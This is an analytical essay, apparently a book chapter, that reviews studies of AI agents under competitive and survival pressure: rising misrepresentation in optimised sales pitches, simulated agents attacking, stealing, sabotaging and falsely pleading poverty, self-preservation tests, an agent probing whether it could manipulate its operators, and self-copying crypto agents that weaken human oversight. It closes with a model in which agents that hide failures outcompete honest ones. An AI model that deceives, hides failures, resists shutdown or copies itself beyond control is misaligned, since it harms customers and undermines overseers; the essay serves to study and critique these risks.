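In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models on the choices of simulated audiences. In the sales version, a model wrote two pitches for a product from its Amazon description and was told to stay true to that description. Twenty simulated customers, played by GPT-4o-mini, each chose the product they would buy. El and Zou then trained the model to produce text more like the winning pitch. A second method, called text feedback, also trained it to predict the customers' reasons. Similar experiments used campaign statements for voters and news posts for social media users.

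This is selection among texts, followed by changes to one model's weights. The models had no balances to maintain, and none died or reproduced. The two models were small ones, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4o checked how often their texts contained various problems before training and after training with text feedback:

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
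| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Unsupported figures in campaigns | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Populist language in campaigns | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Unsupported figures in news posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts in news posts | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, but most changes were small. El and Zou use the term disinformation, though they checked only for numbers that did not appear in the source material. Such numbers became almost three times as common in Qwen's news posts, which was the largest change. They became less common in Llama's posts, even though those posts won more often after training.

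El and Zou's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different versions of Llama. The version whose win rate rose 6.3 points had 5.7% more misrepresentation, and the version with 14% more gained 5.9 points. The 14% rise was only from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more pitches per thousand. El and Zou ran the check three times, and in two of those runs the rates before and after training were identical.

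A repeat of the experiments described customers only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Misrepresentation in Llama's pitches then rose more clearly, from 2.4% to 3.6% with text feedback. Populist language increased again for both models, but averaged over both models and training methods, unsupported figures in campaigns did not increase and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. The harmful effects of competition therefore depended on both the audience and the task.

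Human participants also preferred the trained model's sales pitches, choosing them in 56% of 925 comparisons with the original model's. Misrepresentations were too rare to explain this preference on their own. Training may have favoured a more persuasive style that occasionally led to false claims, which would make the claims a correlated trait. But an invented detail can also help sell a product. One trained model described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. Showing customers the same pitch with and without the false detail would test whether the detail itself makes them more likely to buy.

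### When buyers are harmed

Pressure to cut costs or win customers harms buyers when good work is more expensive to produce than bad work and buyers do not check what they receive. Suppose careful work costs a seller k more than careless work and lowers the chance of an error by a. If the buyer checks a fraction q of the work, and the seller loses L for each error found, careful work is more profitable only when

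qaL > k

Without checks, q is zero and the careless seller always has the advantage.

The final averages from the two arithmetic markets can represent two types of seller. The careful type writes 443 tokens and is right 94% of the time, while the careless type writes 160 and is right 10% of the time. If tokens cost 1 unit each, careful work costs 283 units more and lowers the chance of an error by 84 percentage points. If sellers were fined 500 units for each error caught, buyers would have to check at least 67% of answers to make careful work more profitable, but with a fine of 5,000, checking 7% would be enough.

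The price must also cover the cost of good work. At the experiment's price of 100 units, a careful seller that paid for its tokens would go bankrupt even if it never made an error. At 500 units, with every answer checked and a fine of 500 for each error, the careful seller would gain 27 units per answer and the careless seller would lose 110. Without checks, the careful seller would gain 57 units per answer and the careless one 340.

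A seller can cut costs without hurting buyers if the cheaper method works as well. For example, a seller that uses a calculator instead of writing out pages of arithmetic saves tokens and makes fewer mistakes.

When buyers cannot judge quality before a purchase, a marketplace can hold sellers responsible for it afterwards. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) tested language-model sellers under several kinds of economic pressure, described to them in prompts. Combining reputation scores with warranties kept deception close to zero when sellers faced higher fees or debt. In a price war, deception was about as common as with reputation scores alone, perhaps because low prices left sellers too little to pay for good quality.

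Reputation works only if buyers can discover bad quality and connect it to the seller. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) describes one market in which customers cannot recognise experts from one round to the next, so a mistreated customer cannot avoid that expert later. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) describes a dishonest seller with several identities, each with its own reputation and writing style. Buyers who learn to avoid one identity may then buy the same poor goods from another.

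## What language-model agents do when survival depends on resources

A language model enters any simulation with habits from its training. If it attacks a neighbour on the first day, before any agent has died or reproduced, selection in that simulation cannot be the reason. The attack is *elicited* behaviour, meaning that a prompt has drawn it out of a trained model. *Selected* behaviour becomes common because agents with some heritable trait leave more copies than agents without it.

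Evidence of selection requires heritable differences between agents as well as births and deaths. If every agent runs on the same model with the same instructions, an attacker's offspring are no more likely to attack than any other agent's. Attacks can still become more frequent, for example because food runs out and the model responds to hunger in the same way in every agent. Ideally, a study also includes a neutral control, like the one Pilgrim and colleagues used for their market. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) makes a similar comparison in small models that pass on a mutated "genome", and found that content under selection adapted while neutral content drifted.

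A designer may be able to stop an elicited behaviour at once by changing the prompt or the model, but a selected behaviour can return because mutation may produce it again and the environment still rewards it.

### Two starving agents

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed language-model agents in a world modelled on Sugarscape. Moving uses 2 units of energy, staying still uses 1 and reproducing uses 150, while each piece of food provides 50. An agent that runs out of energy dies. Agents can give energy to others nearby, or kill them and take theirs. The researchers did not give the agents a goal of survival, but they explained these rules in the prompt, which included the words "You can attack and kill other agents".

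In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units each and no food. The published percentages are all multiples of one-sixth, and the standard deviations match six trials for each model and prompt. In trials out of six, the results were:

| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game | Shared | Shared when told it was a game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
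| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best-known figure, GPT-4o's attack rate of 83.3%, represents attacks in five of six trials. The rate fell to 16.7%, or one trial, when the researchers added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game". Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 8% of the time. The attack rates of zero are also uncertain, since a model that attacks in 39% of such situations would still have about a 5% chance of never attacking in six trials. The paper's text describes Gemini 2.5 Flash as peaceful under the standard prompt, which contradicts the paper's table.

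Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's attacks reflect a genuine survival instinct, because the attacks became rarer when the model took the situation for a game. But if one sentence can prevent most of the attacks, they may equally be a response to the prompt's wording. With no food, attacking could also only delay death. Killing the other agent at once gave the attacker at most about 20 more steps, though the agents did not know that food would never appear.

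Another test examined whether agents would follow an instruction that put their survival at risk. They were told to fetch treasure from the north, and in one version the path crossed poison that the prompt described as deadly. GPT-4o obeyed in every trial when the path was safe and in a third of trials when it was poisoned. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always obeyed. An agent that turned back may have avoided death for its own sake, or it may have judged that a dead agent could not deliver the treasure.

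Longer runs included births, deaths and a cap of 60 agents. GPT-4o agents shared often and sometimes attacked, while GPT-4.1-mini agents tried to reproduce often and shared little. In a separate run with GPT-4o-mini, most agents reproduced as soon as they had about 150 units, but some saved much more first. Evolution needs inherited differences, but all the agents in a run had the same model and standing instructions. Their behaviour differed because of circumstances and the randomness in the model's answers, so offspring did not inherit the differences.

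Threats outside such worlds have similar effects. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) presents 1,000 test cases in which an AI system faces a threat to its existence. Most of the models tested sometimes took harmful risks to preserve themselves. Here too, the test scenarios elicited the behaviour.

### Hunger and mating

If hunger elicits attacks, changing what agents compete for might prevent them. Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, tested this with 16 agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The title refers to a psychological law according to which performance is best under moderate stress. Each agent paid an upkeep in food every turn and could gather, move, rest, train, trade or attack. Pasichnyk ran the game twice at the lowest upkeep and once at each of the others:

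| Upkeep | Trades | Attacks | Survivors | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 and 12 | 76 and 85 | 3 and 4 | 60 |
| 4 | 12 | 63 | 2 | 60 |
| 5 | 29 | 61 | 2 | 60 |
| 6 | 16 | 39 | 1 | 58 |
| 7 | 8 | 19 | 1 | 20 |

Pasichnyk concludes that cooperation peaks under medium pressure, but the peak comes from a single run. The totals also depend on how long agents lived. Trades rose from less than 2% of all actions at an upkeep of 2 to 4% at an upkeep of 7, while attacks fell from about 12% to 9%. Total attacks fell much more sharply, from 76 or 85 to 19.

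Eight food sources each produced 3 units a turn, or 24 in total, enough to support only 12 of the 16 agents at an upkeep of 2 and fewer than five at an upkeep of 5. At least four agents therefore had to die eventually in the mildest version, and most had to die in every other version.

In another version, agents could reproduce. Half could propose mating and the other half could accept or refuse. Upkeep was again 2, but no agent attacked in 40 turns. The agents traded six times, sent eight messages and had three offspring from 17 attempts. Seven of the 19 agents died, although Pasichnyk describes this version as a softer pressure that all agents survive.

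The lack of attacks is hard to attribute to mating because this version also had a smaller grid, fewer turns and a new action for sending messages, and Pasichnyk ran it only once. A better test would change only whether agents could reproduce. Offspring inherited a mutated mixture of their parents' attributes, such as strength and charisma, but three births are far too few for selection to have made the population peaceful.

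These runs also show how much the setting matters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet attacked dozens of times in these runs, while two other Claude models never attacked in the trials by Masumori and Ikegami, so a few peaceful trials don't establish that one company's models are peaceful in every setting.

### A town with different models

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) compared models over a longer period by running simulated towns of ten agents for up to 15 days. Each agent constantly loses energy and dies if it runs out. To recharge, agents need *compute credits*, which they earn by presenting their achievements for a vote. They can also give credits away or steal them. The rules forbid theft, violence, arson and deception, but the agents have tools for the first three.

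The roles and rules were the same in all five towns. Four towns used one model each, and the fifth used a mixture:

| Model | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Confirmed false claims of poverty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Mixture | 3 | 352 | 7 |

The crime totals come from *EMERGENCE WORLD*, a report by Emergence AI, the company that built the simulation. Akkil and colleagues, who work there, count only 237 crimes in the mixed town.

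Crime does not seem to have helped agents survive. For *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) studied the original logs and rebuilt the town. They found that agents had apparently died from lack of energy, and that crime had brought the criminals nothing of value. In both versions of the town, some agents died with credits to spare because they had stopped recharging, which is hard to reconcile with a strong survival instinct.

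Some crimes probably followed from the agents' instructions. The prompt presents influence as one of an agent's needs and lists punching and intimidation among the ways to gain it, although it also calls physical violence criminal. One character, Anchor, is a mediator who must "manufacture productive conflict", if necessary through physical confrontation. In one study in the rebuilt town, where crime was profitable, Anchor committed 827 of the 917 crimes. The other nine agents ran on the same Grok model but had different roles.

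All five original towns had the same roles, so roles cannot explain the differences between them. The models probably explain much of the gap between the Gemini town, which had hundreds of crimes, and the Claude town, which had none. Akkil and colleagues report that repeated runs had broadly similar outcomes, but their figures come from one run per town. The exact counts are weak evidence, because three runs of the rebuilt town under identical rules ranged from no crimes to 33.

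The Claude town had no crimes but the most confirmed deception. Agents told others that they had no credits and would soon shut down when, according to the records, they still had some. The Claude agents may have deceived more than the Grok agents partly because they had more time, as all ten lived for the whole run while the Grok agents died within four days. Counting only punches and thefts would have left out this way of taking resources. If rich agents could have copied themselves, false appeals might have spread for as long as others kept answering them.

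### Does bad company spread crime?

Emergence AI argues that safe agents can learn harmful norms from others, because Claude agents committed crimes in the mixed town but not in their own. The evidence is thin, since the two Claude agents committed only three crimes in 8,168 actions, all by the same agent. The Grok agents' behaviour also suggests that agents don't mainly copy the criminals around them. Their crimes fell from 4.6% of their actions in the Grok town to 0.4% in the mixed town, even though two Gemini agents there committed 216 of the 237 crimes.

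Akkil and colleagues suggest that peaceful neighbours restrained the Grok agents. But Grok had only three of the ten roles in the mixed town, and Gemini played Anchor. Comparing the same roles in both towns would be fairer, and swapping the models between roles over repeated runs would be better.

Crime in the mixed town rose quickly and then levelled off when, according to Emergence AI, seven of the ten agents died, though Akkil and colleagues say the levelling off could reflect growing restraint. Survival did not depend only on energy, since Mira, one of the two main offenders, cast the deciding vote for its own removal.

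Deaths in the mixed town changed how common each model was, but no new agents appeared in any town. Residents of the mixed town voted to create one and wrote it a welcome letter, but it never arrived. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, citing the researchers, attributed the crimes to agents having had time to "evolve distinct personality traits". The agents' personalities may have developed as their memories grew, but any such change would have happened within individual lives, not through selection over generations.

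### Paying to think

In Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli (2026), in *The Energy Society*, the agents' own reasoning drains their energy. Generating T tokens costs

C = 0.015 × T × √S

Here S is the size of the model in billions of parameters, so a thousand tokens use 30 units of energy for a model of size 4 and 45 for one of size 9. Each day, five agents make recommendations to each other and then choose whether to attempt a job, donate energy or stay idle. Correct answers earn 200, 500 or 800 units, depending on difficulty, and agents that solve the same job share the reward. An agent with no energy stops until another agent donates energy to it.

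The researchers ran each version five times for up to 30 days. When they told agents to maximise their own energy, the three smaller models stayed active throughout, while the two larger ones, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, stayed active for an average of 14 and 5 days respectively. Without the size charge, no agent ran out of energy, although this change also reduced the energy the smaller models used per token. The agents did not reproduce, but if survivors had done so with the size charge in place, the smaller models would probably have spread.

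Donations became common when the goal was changed to the total energy of all agents. Donations made up 29% of the actions of one small model, Gemma4-E4B, which had made none under the selfish goal. It also ran out of energy in two of the five runs, which had never happened before. Most donations went to the two larger models, which used more energy than they earned. The prompt therefore produced generosity that selection on individual energy balances would tend to remove.

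Hansen and colleagues also tested sabotage. An agent could spend 10 units to make a job worthless to anyone who attempted it. Only Qwen3-8B did this, four times, and only when its goal was to maximise its own energy. The rarity of sabotage is weak evidence of goodwill, because sabotage earned the agents nothing and took up an action they could have used to work.

Selection could reward sabotage more than the agents' instructions did. If a rival would have earned 800 units from a job, destroying that job lowers the four rivals' average balance by 200. The saboteur gains relative to them if it gives up less than 200 units, including what it could have earned from a job of its own. The experiment included no copying, so it cannot show whether sabotage would spread.

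The agents could also harm each other in a less obvious way, by recommending the same job to several rivals, who would then have to share the reward. They did this more often under the selfish goal, which may have been manipulation or poor planning.

### Old models and artificial worlds

Agents' behaviour can change with each new model. GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials, while GPT-4.1, a later model from the same company, attacked in none. Most of the models in these experiments are small, cheap or several generations old, and the Grok model from the original town is no longer available. The attack rates therefore apply to particular models under particular prompts and are a poor basis for predicting what current models would do.

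Agents may also realise that they are in a simulation. Emergence AI reports that the agent Mira began testing whether its public posts could manipulate the human operators. A model that thinks nobody can get hurt might attack more freely than it would outside the simulation, or it might behave well because it suspects a test. The game prompt made GPT-4o less aggressive but left Gemini 2.5 Pro unchanged, so no simple correction is possible.

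### Inherited morals

In two other experiments, agents differed in something they could pass on. In *Why Are We Moral?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) simulated hunter-gatherers with four moral types, each defined by a prompt. Universal agents care about everyone, reciprocal agents about those who return the concern, kin-focused agents about their family, and selfish agents only about themselves. All four types can collect plants, hunt, share food, fight and rob each other. Health points serve as their resource balance, and agents with enough of them can reproduce. Offspring inherit their parents' type without mutation.

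Each run began with two agents of each type. The table shows the number of runs in which a type still had members after 80 steps:

| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful food | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to communicate | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Moral types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Selfish agents survived in 4 of the 20 runs, and universal agents in 12. When food was scarce, selfish agents sometimes attacked each other as rivals, and kin-focused agents attacked them too. Zhou and colleagues conclude that selection strongly disfavours selfishness.

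The prompts elicited each type's behaviour, and selection could then change how common each type was. But selfish agents were defined as not caring for their young, which put them at a disadvantage because newborns usually needed food from a parent to survive. The experiment may therefore show that neglecting offspring is a poor strategy, without showing that robbery is. A selfish type that fed its own young would be close to the kin-focused type, which survived most often when food was plentiful.

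Drift is another problem, because a type with only two founders can disappear after a couple of unlucky hunts. A control that gave all four labels the same instructions would show how often this happens by chance. The comparisons between settings are weaker still, because each changed setting had only four runs. Zhou and colleagues argue that universal agents do best when it is difficult to judge others. This fits the runs with hidden types, but reciprocal agents survived more often when there was less time to communicate.

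Without mutation, no fifth type could appear, such as one that was generous in public and robbed others in secret.

### Inherited advice

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) describes an experiment in which new strategies could appear. Twelve agents started each generation with 10 units and played 12 rounds in changing pairs. In each pair, one agent could donate some or all of its balance, and the other received twice that amount. Donors saw how the recipient and some earlier partners had recently behaved. If everyone always donated everything, the average final balance would be 30,720 units, but an agent could keep its own units and still receive from others.

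The six richest agents in each generation survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores and were told to adapt those strategies into their own. Each of three models was tested in five runs of ten generations. Cooperation increased in three of the five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and decreased in all five with GPT-4o. Gemini 1.5 Flash showed little overall improvement.

Initial generosity may have mattered as well as the model. In the three successful Claude runs, the first generation donated 50%, 53% and 54% on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a population needs a minimum level of generosity at the start, though five runs are too few to establish what that level is.

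Cooperation can rise in this design even if selection works against it. Suppose the six richest agents donate 46% on average and the six that the experimenters remove donate 54%, so the population's average is 50%. If their replacements read the survivors' advice and decide to donate 58%, the average rises to (46 + 58)/2 = 52%, even though the less generous half survived.

Vallinder and Hughes recognise this possibility. In the best Claude run, new agents were often more generous than the survivors, while in the best GPT-4o run they were often less generous. Selection may also have contributed, since in several generations the Claude survivors were more generous than the agents that dropped out, but its effect appears weak. A neutral control, in which new agents read the advice of randomly chosen predecessors, would help separate selection from bias in the rewriting.

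In another version, donors could spend some of their units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. This option raised average balances among Claude agents, which used it in only 0.06% of encounters. Gemini agents used it in 14% of encounters and became much poorer. Among 12 agents, spending 1 unit to destroy 2 lowers rivals' average balance by only 0.18. Such punishment is therefore worthwhile only if it changes others' behaviour or pushes a close competitor out of the top six.

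The underlying conflict persists in newer models. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini in three games about shared costs, risks and resources. When simulated users copied the assistants that earned most, selfish strategies came to dominate large groups in all three games. In groups of four, competition between groups preserved some cooperation in two of the games. A model that can write a cooperative strategy on request may therefore still act selfishly for most of its users if they keep choosing whichever instructions earn them more.

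## Selection among AI systems in the real economy

Outside simulations, a person or company normally pays for the computing time an agent uses. Since late 2024, a few projects have tried to make agents pay for it themselves, so that an agent stops running if it earns too little. These agents have a real resource balance, but they are under selection only if they also meet Lewontin's three conditions: variation, differential fitness and heredity.

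### Agents that sell their own coins

Marvin Tong and the company Phala Network launched Spore.fun in December 2024 as a "Hunger Games for AI agents". Each agent is a language model with a memory, a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet. When an agent starts, it issues a *meme coin*, a cryptocurrency whose price depends almost entirely on public attention. It promotes the coin on X and uses the money it raises to rent computing time. If the coin's total value reaches $500,000, the agent can produce offspring. If the coin doesn't reach that value within a set period, such as 14 days, the agent shuts itself down. Offspring inherit their parent's settings, and the design adds random changes to details such as posting frequency and prompt style.

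*Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) studied the original agent's posts, traced transactions across the generations and interviewed the developers. The original agent had two offspring, Adam and Eve, followed by generations of six, four and one. By May 2025, all 13 descendants had died. The original was still running, with a coin worth $1.1 million and about $114,000 in its wallet.

The design meets all three conditions, but there is no good evidence that selection took place. Every agent ran on the same language model, and Adam and Eve had identical code, yet the two came to differ. Adam posted that it wanted "no human-interaction features" in its offspring, while Eve welcomed suggestions from the public in its posts. Hu and Rong attribute this difference to the different conversations stored in each agent's memory, so it was learned. Tong then drew up separate rules for the two family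 lines, which could have made the difference heritable, but only through a developer's decision.

Chance and fashion also strongly influenced which agents succeeded. The average number of offspring per agent rose from 2 to 3, then fell to 0.67, 0.25 and 0. A slump in the meme coin market could explain that fall without any change in the agents. With only 14 agents in total, random drift could easily have hidden any effect of their traits.

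People often intervened in the agents' evolution, although Phala advertises that it happens "without human intervention". Automated traders known as snipers bought up newborn agents' coins the moment they went on sale, which drove away ordinary buyers. The developers wrote a patch that spread each launch over seven candidate coins, and later one that abandoned any launch with suspicious buying. Hu and Rong compare this to an evolutionary arms race, though the defences were written by the developers rather than evolved by the agents. The developers also kept a switch that could end any agent, and X could limit or suspend the agents' accounts. Chaffer, Cotlage and Goldston (2025) write in *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* that people who held a parent's coins could vote on the traits of its offspring.

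If selection had taken hold, it might have rewarded harm to the people who bought the coins. An agent's income came from speculators, and it could keep that income even if they later lost money. Under the rules that Chaffer and colleagues describe, a dead agent's remaining funds went back to its parent. A parent could therefore have gained from offspring that attracted a burst of buying and then died. (Hu and Rong describe a different rule, under which the money went to a common fund.)

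### Budgets without copies

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) report on six agents that had been running on the open internet for about twelve weeks. The agents used models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and one of them ran on a local machine. Each model call reduced an agent's budget, and running out counted as death. The agents had no assigned task, but they could post, write, make music and try to sell their work.

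No agent earned enough to keep running after the starting balance of $600 ran out. Early on, agents used up most of the daily budget by waking every five minutes, even when they only went back to sleep. Websites also blocked them with phone checks and tests meant to keep out bots. From 9 May 2026, the researchers kept the agents alive with an allowance of $15 a day. In mid-June, a stranger paid $5 for a book of essays that an agent called sami had put together, which was the first money any of the agents had earned independently.

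OpenLife's agents vary in their models, memories and written descriptions of themselves. But Masumori and colleagues report no copying between agents, so a successful agent cannot become more common. An agent rewrites the files that its next session will read, which carries its habits forward, but this is closer to memory than to reproduction. The agents also designed an "Escape Pod" that would move an encrypted copy of an agent elsewhere after its host machine died, which would preserve that agent without adding another. Once the allowance began, the budget no longer removed unsuccessful agents.

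An earlier project by three of the researchers did include copying. *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (2024) describes a program that copies itself on Ethereum, a public network that runs programs and records payments. The researchers ran it in 2022 on a test network, where the currency has no real value.

Masumori and colleagues saw no OpenLife agent try to seize resources or escape containment. This is mildly reassuring about the models, especially since the researchers had removed a standing instruction against self-preservation, replication and the pursuit of power. But it does not test what selection would favour, because an agent with an allowance could survive without taking anything from others, and if one had done so, no offspring could have inherited the habit.

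The agents were more often at risk from other people. One accepted a software access key from an unsolicited email and used it to run a command before checking who had sent the email. Spore.fun's agents had a similar weakness, because internet trolls could repeat an insult until it filled an agent's memory and the agent began repeating it too. Agents that hold money in a real economy will attract thieves and vandals, so selection there could favour suspicion before it favours aggression.

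### A design for self-copying agents

Automaton is a free template for an AI agent that pays for its computing from its own wallet. Its creator announced it in February 2026 as an AI that "earns its existence" and replicates without a human. Christopher (2026) explains in *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* that the agent regularly checks its balance, saves money when the balance is low and stops when the balance reaches zero. Conway Research, which publishes the template, summarises the rule as "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." A related service, Conway Cloud, offers to sell agents servers and access to models without human registration.

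BestHub's *Automaton* lists parts of the code that produce offspring, track family lines and let an agent modify itself. These could supply all three conditions. But Christopher, writing three days after the announcement, describes no agent that had covered its costs or made a working copy of itself, and notes that nobody had yet verified that Conway Cloud worked at any meaningful scale.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, objected that such agents lengthen the feedback loop between humans and AI. People would take longer to notice what an agent was doing and correct it. These delays are more serious when agents can copy themselves. If a harmful agent and its copies each made one copy a week, there would be two agents to shut down after one week and 256 after eight.

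### Hendrycks's argument

None of these projects shows selection among agents that cover their own costs. Hendrycks argues that the ordinary market for AI may be enough for selection to occur. His premises are that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both are true, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

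The first premise starts from competition among companies and among armies. Those that hand more decisions to AI gain an advantage over those that hold back, so human oversight shrinks. AI systems vary because many developers build them and users adapt them to different jobs. They also have a form of heredity, since new systems reuse the designs, data and code of earlier ones or imitate their behaviour. Hendrycks points out that heredity requires only that each version resemble the one before, not biological reproduction. Systems also differ in fitness, because people adopt and imitate some more than others.

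This is plausible, but it does not show which traits will spread. Web browsers, one of Hendrycks's examples, meet the same conditions. Developers copied the features that made browsers popular, and browsers became faster and more secure.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the second premise. Hendrycks defines selfishness as behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. To show how selfishness could spread, he imagines that some companies forbid their agents to break the law, while others tell them only not to get caught. The second kind of agent has all the options of the first and some extra ones, so it will generally do better. An agent may also spread because it appears useful, even if it is not.

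Extra options are an advantage only if an agent uses them well and nobody penalises it for having them. Breaking a rule is profitable only if the gain exceeds the expected fine. Where fines are high, an agent that always obeys the rule can do better than one that often misjudges the risk. Customers who would share the blame for a violation may also prefer an agent that cannot break the law.

Hendrycks also defines selfishness very broadly, writing that an AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly. A market can reward such an AI because it does the work better or more cheaply. The spread of these systems therefore does not show that markets will also reward agents that cheat their customers.

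### The comparison with domestication

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine* (2025). They accept that AI development meets the minimal definition of natural selection. But they draw on Godfrey-Smith's work to say that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, and they argue that it becomes less so as intelligent planners take control of it.

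They compare AI development to the domestication of animals. An aggressive wild animal may have more offspring, but a dog that attacks people usually gets no chance to breed. Boudry explains in an article for Human Progress that an animal is domesticated if humans control its reproduction. The outcome then depends on what breeders want, and some have wanted dogs that attack other animals. Companies, regulators and consumers mostly want AI systems that are obedient and helpful, so even fierce competition between companies doesn't necessarily favour selfish systems.

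Boudry and Friederich concede that superintelligent AIs could pose a grave danger to human societies if they were "going feral", reproducing without human supervision and competing in a truly Darwinian way. Their disagreement with Hendrycks is therefore mainly about whether humans will keep control of copying.

Spore.fun shows that control of copying can be hard to classify. Human buyers determined which agents reached the $500,000 threshold and so reproduced. But many buyers presumably bought a coin because they expected its price to rise, without caring how the agent's offspring would behave, so they were not breeding agents for good behaviour. Human choice protects people only if it depends on the traits that matter to them.

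### Bred and freely evolving AI

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels drew a similar distinction in *Evolvable AI*, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. In a *breeder* scenario, humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In an *ecosystem* scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control weakens. The researchers argue that selfish replication in ecosystems "reliably gives rise to" cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems. This is too strong as a general rule. Parasites soon evolved in Tierra, but stealing stayed rare in the main experiments with Z80 programs, and how the programs received energy and copied themselves affected how much they stole.

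The three researchers also argue that AI development is moving towards the ecosystem scenario. One of their examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which takes a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests it. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that this is still breeding, because human designers chose the programming problems used as tests.

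One main objection to the comparison with domestication is that farmers bred animals and plants for traits such as fur colour or the taste of milk, which do not affect human control, while developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which might. Boudry answers that chess programs have far surpassed the best human players without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves. It lacks a wallet, access to servers and the ability to copy itself, so it is weak evidence about agents that have all three.

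The other objection is that AI has no single breeder. Anyone can copy and change a model whose weights are public. Even if its developers selected for obedience, a social media platform may later select versions that hold users' attention, and criminals may select versions that are good at attacking. Boudry replies that domestication has always worked this way, through the separate decisions of many farmers and dog owners. If a criminal breeds a harmful agent, the harm comes from the criminal's intentions, not from blind evolution.

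This distinction matters more for the remedy than for the victims, because policing can address a crime but not a selection pressure. Boudry adds that breeders with different tastes should produce many kinds of AI, which makes it less likely that one selfish kind will take over. That argument is weaker where buyers share a preference. A law firm and a game studio need different work from their agents, but both will prefer an agent that seems to have finished the job.

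Boudry raised these objections in a commentary in the same journal in July 2026. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered that society should act before the danger is certain, because the worst possible outcomes include society's collapse. They also cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting or exploited security flaws in other machines to do so. They acknowledged that this ability did not evolve, but argued that it could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin.

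A copy also needs computing time, and the OpenLife agents could not earn enough to pay for theirs. An agent that can break into other people's machines could steal it instead. Uncontrolled copying may therefore become possible through theft before agents can earn enough legally to pay for it.

Boudry objects in *What Does AI Want?* that a precautionary approach tends to overlook a technology's benefits, as it did with nuclear power and genetically modified crops. This is a reason to prefer narrow restrictions over broad ones, but it is a weak argument against restricting self-copying agents, which have few obvious benefits that supervised copying could not provide.

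### What buyers can observe

Müller and colleagues also argue that breeding itself can go wrong. As AI systems become more complex, people can judge them only by what they do, and rare but catastrophic failures may never appear in a test. Suppose an agent fails badly in one job in 10,000. A test of 1,000 jobs would miss the problem about 90% of the time, but a million real jobs would produce about 100 failures.

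Boudry accepts that developers will increasingly select on visible behaviour, but notes that dog breeders did so for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. Buyers of AI may find bad behaviour harder to spot than breeders did, however, because a dog's bite is obvious, while an agent's false report works only as long as the customer does not notice it.

Suppose two kinds of agent each fail at 10% of their jobs. The honest kind admits every failure, and half of the affected customers leave, so it loses 5% of its customers per round. The other kind hides its failures. Customers discover a fifth of them and always leave when they do, so it loses 2% per round. If both kinds start with the same number of customers and attract no new ones, the dishonest kind will have 65% of the remaining customers after 20 rounds. All the customers would rather have an honest agent, but their choices favour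 the dishonest kind as long as they discover fewer than half of the hidden failures.

If developers keep and build on the versions of a language model that retain the most customers, successful deception affects which traits survive. This is a problem for another of Boudry's arguments, that a deployed model has nothing to gain from deception because its future copies do not depend on deceiving anyone. The model needs no goals of its own for this selection to happen. In the simulated market that charged for tokens, accuracy collapsed because nobody paid for it.

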